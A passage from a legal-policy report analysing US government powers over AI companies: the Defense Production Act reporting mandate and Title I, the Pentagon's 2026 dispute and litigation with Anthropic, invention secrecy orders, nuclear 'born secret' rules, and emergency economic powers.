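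Later events supported Mehra's suggestion that judges might extend the doctrine from agency rules to presidential orders. By February 2026, as Rozenshtein notes, the Supreme Court had used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A future reporting order that cost companies far more than Biden's, or made them wait for approval, would be at greater risk of being struck down.

At the hearing, the mandate's defenders gave a poor answer to the charge that Biden had bypassed Congress. Chilson pointed out that Congress was considering 28 AI bills. Representative Gerald Connolly replied that this Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and that the president had to fill the gap. A president does not gain Congress's powers because Congress is slow, though Connolly's reply may be a good political argument. A better answer would have been that Congress had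 already acted when it passed section 705, and again when it expanded the section in 2003.

### Disclosure and free speech

The free speech argument was mostly about what officials might do with the reports. Thierer warned of "jawboning", in which officials privately press a company to change its products' output. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised the First Amendment when Mace asked whether the government should judge what counts as disinformation. Chilson thought people might avoid using AI to express views they believed the government disliked. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the only witness to defend the order, replied that the critics were confusing surveillance with accountability.

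A court would have found it hard to act on these fears before any official had misused a report. The duty to disclose raises a separate First Amendment issue, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Still, a company that tells BIS where its data center is, or how a model did on a hacking test, is giving facts to an agency in confidence, much as it does in a tax return. The company would have had a stronger First Amendment claim if BIS had used its open-ended questions to ask how it chose its model's answers on politics.

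Rozenshtein thinks forced retraining raises a harder constitutional question. If a company's training decisions are a kind of editorial choice, an order to retrain a model could force the company to express values it rejects. A duty to describe a model doesn't require the company to change the model's answers.

### Why no court ruled

Nobody had challenged the mandate in court by July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group that opposed the mandate, did file a lawsuit on January 26, 2024, the day BIS sent out its survey. But it sued under the Freedom of Information Act for information about why the administration had invoked emergency powers, so a win would have given it documents without overturning the mandate.

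A plaintiff challenging the mandate itself would generally have had to show that it harmed them, which was difficult for state governments and think tanks because they had no models to report. BIS had also published almost nothing about what it was asking, so outsiders had little to challenge. At the hearing, Representative William Timmons asked whether chief executives or board members could go to prison for refusing to comply, and neither witness he asked could answer.

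The companies that received the survey were in a better position to sue but had little reason to. Answering took modest effort, and several of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. A lawsuit would have meant publicly fighting the department that also controls their exports over safety reports. The proposed quarterly rule would have given them more to object to, but it bound nobody until it was final, so they could wait for the final version.

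Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed any remaining reason to sue, since judges rarely rule on an order that is no longer in force. Americans for Prosperity (2025) welcomed the revocation as a "critical first step" and accused Biden of abusing emergency powers. The mandate's opponents had won politically, but they had no court judgment that would stop another president from trying again.

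### Asking questions and giving orders

The mandate is thus an example of a president applying the Act to AI developers. No court ruled on whether he had the authority to do so. Courts consider how earlier presidents have used a statute, and Mehra relies on such history too, but a single survey that nobody contested would probably not sway a judge much. Government lawyers may find it more useful, since they can cite it when they draft the next demand.

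Mace asked the witnesses whether a president could use the same reasoning to demand sensitive data from any emerging industry. Chilson replied that the order contained no limiting principle. The Act does contain some limits, including a required connection to national defense, but it defines national defense so broadly that few advanced technologies fall outside it.

The precedent provides much weaker support for giving AI companies orders. Rozenshtein stresses that even if the Act covers AI, each demand needs its own legal basis. Section 705 lets officials ask how a company trained a model and what its tests found, but not forbid a training run, set a safety standard or take the model for the army. To make a company supply a model, the government would have to use Title I, which has different wording and its own unsettled questions. Bullock and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to oversight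 than the mandate's critics, think section 705 could in theory justify many ways of tracking AI development, but they conclude that a full licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly need a new law.

A lawsuit over the mandate would have been riskier for the government than for the companies. A government win would have confirmed its power to ask questions that the companies were already answering. If the government had lost because a judge found commercial AI too remote from national defense, its Title I powers would also have been in doubt, since they depend on the same definition. A narrower loss, such as a ruling that a survey cannot go on forever, would not have affected Title I. Suing would have let the developers test the Act's reach over AI while the government was asking only for information, but they had no strong reason to do so.

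## The power to compel contracts, and the Pentagon's 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic

Title I of the Defense Production Act goes much further than the reporting mandate did. It lets the president tell a company which customers to serve first, which contracts to accept and, perhaps, on what terms. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes. Hegseth never issued the order and instead excluded the company from defense work as a "supply chain risk". Federal courts have since disagreed about whether the law allowed that exclusion.

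### Priority, acceptance and allocation

The priority power, one of the main powers in Title I, lets the president require a company to fill a defense order before any other. Officials mark such a purchase as a "rated order". Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein calls it the Act's workhorse.

A supplier could otherwise escape that duty by declining the order, so the president can also require any company he finds capable of the work to accept and perform a contract. The even broader allocation power lets him distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, describes its wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". An AI developer sells a service that runs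 in data centers, so the wording could cover most of its business. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to research by Baker that Rozenshtein cites.

The conditions for using Title I are mostly easy to meet, since the president only has to deem an order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The Congressional Research Service also lists a stricter test, under which the president must find that a material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot meet defense needs in another way without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The statute attaches this test to controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, although the research service presents it as a condition on Title I in general. The test would therefore probably not apply to an order requiring one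 company to sell one product to the Pentagon.

### Refusing an order, and the price of defiance

A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, requires companies to accept rated orders but lets them refuse in some cases. A company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who is unwilling or unable to meet its regularly established terms of sale or payment. It may also refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer could cite this last exception to withhold a powerful model built for its own researchers and never offered to a customer.

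The Commerce Department can override any of these exceptions, so a company in a dispute with the White House could lose them at short notice.

Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Under another section of the Act, companies that obey owe no damages to the customers they displaced, even if a court later strikes down the order. Obeying first and suing afterward is therefore much safer for a company. Rozenshtein says that Charlie Bullock, the lead author of the Institute for Law & AI study, expected Anthropic to respond to a formal order by complying under protest and immediately asking a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days.

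### What the government could demand of a model

The simplest use of Title I would give the Pentagon priority access to a model that a developer already sells. If computing power ran short, the developer would process the military's requests before those of other customers. The law clearly allows this, but it would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to change the rules for using it.

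An order to supply the same model without the company's usage restrictions is harder to judge. Rozenshtein thinks it depends on whether Claude without the restrictions is an existing product on new terms or a new product. The government could argue that the model's weights and abilities would not change, and that the allocation power explicitly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it does not offer Claude to anyone without them.

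Facts that later came out in court help both sides. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits on military use exist only in the contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, so removing the limits would not change the software. But Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon have always included those limits, and it has never sold the Pentagon an unrestricted version.

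If unrestricted Claude is a new product, the government faces an older disagreement over whether it can make a company accept orders for things the company does not ordinarily make. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can, but he doubts it. If Congress had meant to grant that power, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. The major questions doctrine and the exception for items a company does not supply both favor his reading. But the Commerce Department can override that exception, which suggests that its lawyers take the broader view.

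Bullock thought neither side's argument about the usage restrictions was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed but gave the government a slight edge because the allocation language is broad. That edge might not hold up at trial, since a judge would have almost no modern allocation orders to rely on, and none governing what a software company's customers may do.

The government's case would be weakest if it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its learned reluctance to do certain things. Developers cannot patch such a model the way they patch ordinary software. Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which looks very much like making a new product. The government's best argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. A court might still refuse to order this, as one did when the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock an iPhone, although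 the FBI was relying on a weaker statute. Retraining would also be hard to supervise, because officials would depend on the company's own researchers and might not notice if they did the work badly.

### From "all lawful uses" to a deadline

Intelligence and defense agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

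In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services with a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language.

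Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

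Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

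Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it would have six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

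A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. The formal notice arrived on March 4.

### Why exclusion instead of compulsion

By February 27, Hegseth needed a Title I order less than his threat implied. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic without its cooperation, whereas a Title I order would have left the military relying on a supplier that was obeying under protest and would have risked an early court ruling on the least tested parts of the Act.

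Exclusion could also hurt the company badly. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts and fears. Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate, since it was asking a judge to block the measures. Still, it had refused to drop its limits while facing a threat of roughly that kind. It said dropping them would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A large, credible threat can still fail if the company would rather take the loss than give up what the government wants.

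### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon used two different laws against Anthropic, so the courts could reach different results. One is section 3252 of Title 10, a 2010 provision that lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems. The other is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Each led to a separate designation, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The company challenged both on March 9, the first in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the second directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

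In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that this means covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth and Trump had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that they had given the company no chance to respond before they acted.

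The Pentagon also failed to follow the required procedure. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The notices to Congress omitted the required discussion of less drastic options. Lin did reject one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had no constitutional or statutory authority to tell agencies to stop using its products.

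The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while the case was pending, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war. On September 25, they upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not a supply chain risk as the law defines it.

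| Government action | Intended effect | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled for Anthropic against most of the agencies |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Military contractors end all business with Anthropic | Lin ruled for Anthropic; the government concedes that no statute authorized the ban |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic stays out of the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin ruled for Anthropic |
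| Section 4713 designation | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it cannot make its contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

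### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's position is that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier should not add its own. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the military little in practice, but they would still have given the company a say in what the military could do.

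Michael testified that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Still, a commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that might raise doubts in the middle of a war.

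In court, the government mainly argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. After Lin's ruling, he objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a mission-critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

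This is a good reason to buy from another company but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur, and the evidence for that risk shrank during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government stopped relying on that claim, since nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to the models it has delivered and that the military tests each new one before using it. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Tests may well miss such tampering, but the same worry applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' opaque models.

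Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a government that does not trust a model can stop buying it. Supporters from across the political spectrum filed briefs for the company in the D.C. Circuit, among them 149 former judges, former secretaries of the military services, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Rozenshtein also filed one, some weeks after his analysis of the Title I threat. Anthropic argued in its rehearing request that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the courts let the designation stand, any supplier that holds out for a contract term could face the same label.

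### Indispensable and a risk

On February 24, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both a Title I order and the designation. The order would have implied that the military needed Claude so much that the government had to compel its supply, while the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to have in military systems. Rozenshtein found the two threats hard to reconcile even before the deadline, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later treated the Title I threat as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its software.

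The two claims can be compatible. A military that depends on one supplier is more vulnerable to that supplier's refusal than a military with many alternatives, so a product can be a risk because it is so useful. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on this kind of concern, about whether Claude would be reliable when the military needed it. But a fear of sabotage conflicts with compelling supply, because nobody would force a company to supply more software if they suspected it of planning to corrupt that software.

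The government's later behavior also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

The two threats made more sense as a bargaining tactic, because each gave Anthropic a reason to agree. But the threat to compel Anthropic later helped the company in court, so an official who wants to use either power in the future has reason to choose one before mentioning the other.

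The episode showed other developers that the government was willing to do serious damage to a leading American AI company over a contract clause, and that an appeals court let part of that damage stand. Developers should now expect more harm from refusing the government than they did before. The episode is weaker evidence of a plan for state control, because a government that only wanted to be a customer without restrictions might have behaved in much the same way. This government also chose to push Anthropic out when it could have tried to take control of Claude. The compulsory parts of Title I are still untested on AI.

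### A bill to narrow Title I

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would keep the existing conditions on Title I and require a declared emergency or disaster. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would also move the job of coordinating priority orders across the government from the president to the executive director of the interagency Defense Production Act Committee.

Under the bill, Trump would have had to connect Hegseth's threatened order to a declared emergency, and a disagreement over contract terms would not have been enough. Anthropic could have asked a judge whether access to Claude without two usage limits addressed that emergency, though the government might have won that argument during an armed conflict. The research service also describes nothing in the bill that would settle the main legal question, which is whether a company has to supply a product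 it does not sell.

The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 less than two months after the ultimatum, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by August 13. The bill has not become law, so Title I still applies in its current form.

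## Secrecy orders on inventions and research

The government can use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to stop inventors from disclosing their inventions, even if they have never worked for the government or taken its money. Title I of the Defense Production Act, by contrast, might force an AI developer to supply a product. The Invention Secrecy Act has no expiration date, but it gives the government little power over AI research because it applies only to inventions that someone tries to patent.

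### From application to order

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor has to describe it well enough for others to reproduce it, and the Patent Office publishes the description. A secrecy order stops that publication and forbids the inventor from disclosing the invention.

The Patent Office first screens applications using guidance from the defense agencies. Its main tool is a list of sensitive technologies called the Patent Security Category Review List, according to a document published by the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit group that tracks government secrecy. A declassified version from 2009 includes a category for computers.

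If the Commissioner of Patents thinks publishing an invention might harm national security, the defense agencies can inspect the application. At the Pentagon, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) sends it to the military services and collects their views. One reviewer's recommendation is enough for a secrecy order, according to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*.

The Commissioner cannot overrule an agency that objects to disclosure. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the Commissioner "shall order" secrecy once an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency only has to believe that disclosure "might" be detrimental.

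An order lasts for up to a year, and the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime or a declared national emergency, an order can continue without yearly renewal. Orders stayed in force this way for almost three decades under the emergency President Truman declared in 1950.

The owner of the application can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, or petition the Patent Office to lift or loosen the order. The Patent Office forwards such petitions to the defense agency, where the same officials who first objected may decide them. In USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the Patent Office expects only five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to change one or permit some disclosure, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. Many owners are defense contractors who may not mind the secrecy, but the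 low number also suggests that inventors expect little from petitioning.

Inventors cannot easily avoid a secrecy order by filing in another country. Anyone who invents something in the United States needs a license to apply for a foreign patent sooner than six months after applying at home, and if the invention is under a secrecy order, the agency that objected must agree to the license. However, the USPTO does not show defense agencies applications for inventions made abroad. The Act would therefore miss a method that an American company's researchers invented in London, though Britain has its own secrecy rules.

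### Compensation and punishment

The Patent Office continues to examine an application under a secrecy order. If it finds the invention patentable, it withholds the patent. The inventor can then claim compensation from the agency that requested the order, both for the harm the order caused and for any government use of the invention.

If the agency and the inventor cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. If a company claimed to have lost $100 million and the agency put the loss at $4 million, the agency could pay up to $3 million, and the company would have to sue for the other $97 million. Courts have often rejected such claims because the inventors could not prove actual losses on inventions they had never been free to sell.

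Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The two-year maximum is twice the maximum prison term for defying a Title I order. The Patent Office can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation.

Orders on private inventors may violate the First Amendment. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls them "constitutionally suspect" because they are a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. But the government has avoided a clear ruling. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who invented a defense against heat-seeking missiles, sued in 2014 over two secrecy orders. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before any court decided whether the orders were constitutional. The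 historian Alex Wellerstein told Bloomberg News that officials manage secrecy orders to keep federal courts from setting a precedent.

### How many orders there are

The latest figures are for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an online article, gives 6,543 orders in force, 102 new ones and 30 lifted. That total equals the Patent Office's count of 6,471 a year earlier, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, plus the new orders and minus those lifted. In *Your patent sucks*, a video from February 2026, a patent attorney gives the same total and reports 18 new orders on private inventors, which officials call "John Doe" orders. These orders cover people and businesses that are not working for the government, so they matter most to an AI developer doing its own research.

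| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

New secrecy orders nearly tripled to 356 in 2024. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of them, and the National Security Agency (NSA) requested only two. None were John Doe orders, which are imposed on private inventors, so the increase does not show that the government was increasing its control over commercial research. In 2025, new orders fell by more than two thirds. John Doe orders resumed that year, but there were far fewer than the 43 issued in 2018.

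All these numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 600,000 applications the Patent Office receives each year. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that only about 50 of them receive an order. This fits the counts for 2020 and 2021 but is too low for later years. About one in 1,700 applications received an order in 2024, and about one in 5,900 in 2025. The Patent Office breaks its figures down by agency and type but not by technology, so outsiders can't tell how many orders concern AI.

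### One training method, filed and unfiled

Suppose a developer discovers a training method that halves the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability. Thirty of its researchers know how the method works. The developer applies for a patent in March, and in August an Air Force reviewer objects to its publication.

Until August, the company can publish a paper about the method, because the criminal penalty applies only while an order is in force. Once the paper is out, an order would achieve little. If the company has kept the method to itself, the order prevents it from publishing the details, licensing the method to another firm or explaining it to a partner. Orders usually also forbid telling anyone who did not already know, including the company's own employees. The thirty researchers could keep using the method, since the penalty applies only to disclosure, but the company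 would need permission to teach it to the hundreds of engineers who work on its next large model.

Selling access to a model trained this way would probably be legal, because customers cannot see how the company trained it. Releasing the model's weights would be riskier if an expert could work out the method from them. A rival could also discover the method and publish it, which would leave the company without a secret or a patent.

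If the company never applies for a patent, the Patent Office has no application to screen or place under a secrecy order. The company can keep the method as a trade secret, teach it to all its engineers, or publish it whenever it likes, subject to other laws such as export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security might have learned of the method through the open-ended questions it planned under section 705, but that section gave it no power to order secrecy.

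An order on someone else's application might still restrict a company, because the penalty applies to "whoever" discloses an invention "with knowledge of such order". If a rival had filed for the same method, officials could try to bind the company by telling it about the rival's order. Applying the Act this way to a company that had made the discovery independently would be a stretch, and it would risk the constitutional ruling that the government has avoided.

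A company that keeps an invention as a trade secret instead of filing for a patent has no protection against a rival who makes the same discovery independently. That risk is often acceptable for a training method, because a patent would tell competitors how the method works, and the owner might never find out if they copied it inside their own data centers. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits partly because other intellectual property protections for AI are relatively thin.

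Plenty of AI work goes through the patent system. Esfandiari (2026), in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, reports from an industry count that AI patent grants worldwide passed 100,000 for the first time. But developers decide which inventions to file and can hold back the ones they most want to control, so the Act is a weak threat to frontier developers. It is a greater risk for small companies that need patents to attract investors, and for cryptographers, since the NSA had secrecy orders placed on private researchers in 1978. In 2026, the agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, but it could not order them to.

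### Information that is secret from the start

Nuclear research is subject to much stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the 1954 law that replaced it kept the category. Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category.

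Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, with no government money and no security clearance, has created Restricted Data. Anyone who shares it with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that result.

The Atomic Energy Act also requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material to report it to the government within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application in that time. The Invention Secrecy Act does not require inventors to report inventions they don't try to patent. But the government has rarely classified purely private nuclear work. One exception came in 2001, when the Energy Department classified parts of a laser process for enriching uranium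 developed by an Australian company, Silex Systems.

These rules already cover a small part of the information an AI model might produce. If a model derived a workable hydrogen bomb design from public physics, the design would fall within the wording of the Atomic Energy Act even if no human had written it down. The wording doesn't cover the method for training that model, because the method isn't data about weapons or nuclear material. Bullock and colleagues rate the use of the Act to oversee frontier AI as "somewhat unlikely in the absence of new legislation". Their table of existing powers, which they deliberately made overinclusive, omits the Invention Secrecy Act.

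### The *Progressive* case

The best test of the born secret rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities. When the Energy Department saw a draft, the government sued to stop publication.

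In March, Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against the magazine. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that much of its information was available elsewhere. But he found that some of its ideas were not public and might help a country build a bomb sooner. He wrote that mistakenly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

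Warren explained why his ruling differed from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He pointed out that the Pentagon Papers concerned past events and that no statute had authorized an injunction against the newspapers, whereas the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed one against people about to reveal Restricted Data.

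The injunction lasted about six months. In September, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

The judge in this case was willing to silence a magazine over privately gathered information, but the case is a weak precedent because the order was temporary and no higher court reviewed it. A government that wanted to stop an AI company from publishing a training method could not cite the danger of the hydrogen bomb or rely on a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, so its position would be much closer to the one that lost in the Pentagon Papers case. It would also face the same practical problem as in 1979, that a second person who has worked out the secret can publish it before the court case is over.

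### Why ordinary classification does not cover most private research

The federal government classifies most of its secrets under Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in 2009. The order lets officials classify scientific and technological matters related to national security, which can include AI research. But it applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. A method that a company develops with its own money and staff normally meets none of these conditions.

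The classification system binds private people mainly through their consent. Employees who want access to secrets sign nondisclosure agreements, and companies that want classified contracts accept the government's security rules. An AI developer that adapts a model for an intelligence agency has to protect whatever it learns from the agency, and the contract may make the results of the work secret too. The developer keeps control of its other research, so one worried about classification has good reason to keep its defense projects separate from its commercial ones.

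A president could rewrite the order to include private AI research, but this would accomplish little. Officials could classify a company's document if they obtained a copy, but the company would have signed no agreement to protect it, and no statute would make it a crime for the company to publish its own discovery. The government could instead offer to fund the research on condition that the results stay secret, but a rich company could decline.

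### What Congress would have to pass

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that Biden administration officials raised the idea of classifying the mathematics behind AI. To treat AI research as nuclear research was treated, Congress would have to define the secret information and ban people from sharing it, whether or not they had signed an agreement with the government. It would also have to let courts issue injunctions, since Judge Robert Warren relied on such a provision in United States v. Progressive, and require companies to report new discoveries, since officials would not otherwise know about them. Researchers would need security clearances or permits to keep working with methods they had invented.

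The definition would be the hardest part to write. Restricted Data concerns a few rare materials and their uses. The methods for training a dangerous AI model are largely the same as those for training a translation program, and researchers worldwide have published extensively on them. A broad definition would outlaw ordinary work in universities and hospitals, but a narrow one, limited for example to methods used in training runs above a certain size, could miss a discovery that made large runs unnecessary.

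Secrecy could also slow the industry the government wants to protect. In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025) argues that the United States leads in AI largely because of forty years of openly shared software. Massey, a Marine Corps lawyer who wants more regulation of AI models, also sees that openness as a security problem. Frontier developers already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so they might lose less from a secrecy law than universities and small companies would. But frontier developers would still need permission to hire foreign researchers or to share work between offices in different countries.

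Even a carefully written law would face a First Amendment challenge. The government would have to convince judges that publishing a training method could cause harm comparable to publishing the design of a hydrogen bomb. That argument is easier to make for a method that helps a model design biological weapons than for one that makes training cheaper.

The government controlled nuclear technology through ownership and licensing as well as secrecy. The 1946 Act made the government the owner of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that produced it, and the 1954 Act let private companies run reactors under license. The equivalent for AI would be public ownership of the largest computing clusters or a license for each large training run. Under a secrecy law alone, a company could still train and sell any model as long as it kept its training methods secret.

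## Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the main law behind American economic sanctions, lets the president block or regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Executive Order 14110 used it alongside the DPA to find out which foreigners were training large AI models on American cloud services. IEEPA carries much harsher penalties than the DPA. But it covers only property and transactions with a foreign connection, so it threatens an AI developer's foreign business more than its domestic research.

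### How an emergency gives the president power

IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 and extended to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. Presidents later used that law for purposes as varied as discouraging gold hoarding and taxing imports, as Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) recount in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. In the 1970s, congressional committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years, and Congress wrote IEEPA to limit the president's power.

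*International Emergency Economic Powers*, as the law is titled in the United States Code, lets the president investigate, block, regulate, compel or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes at least in substantial part from outside the country. The president may use the powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

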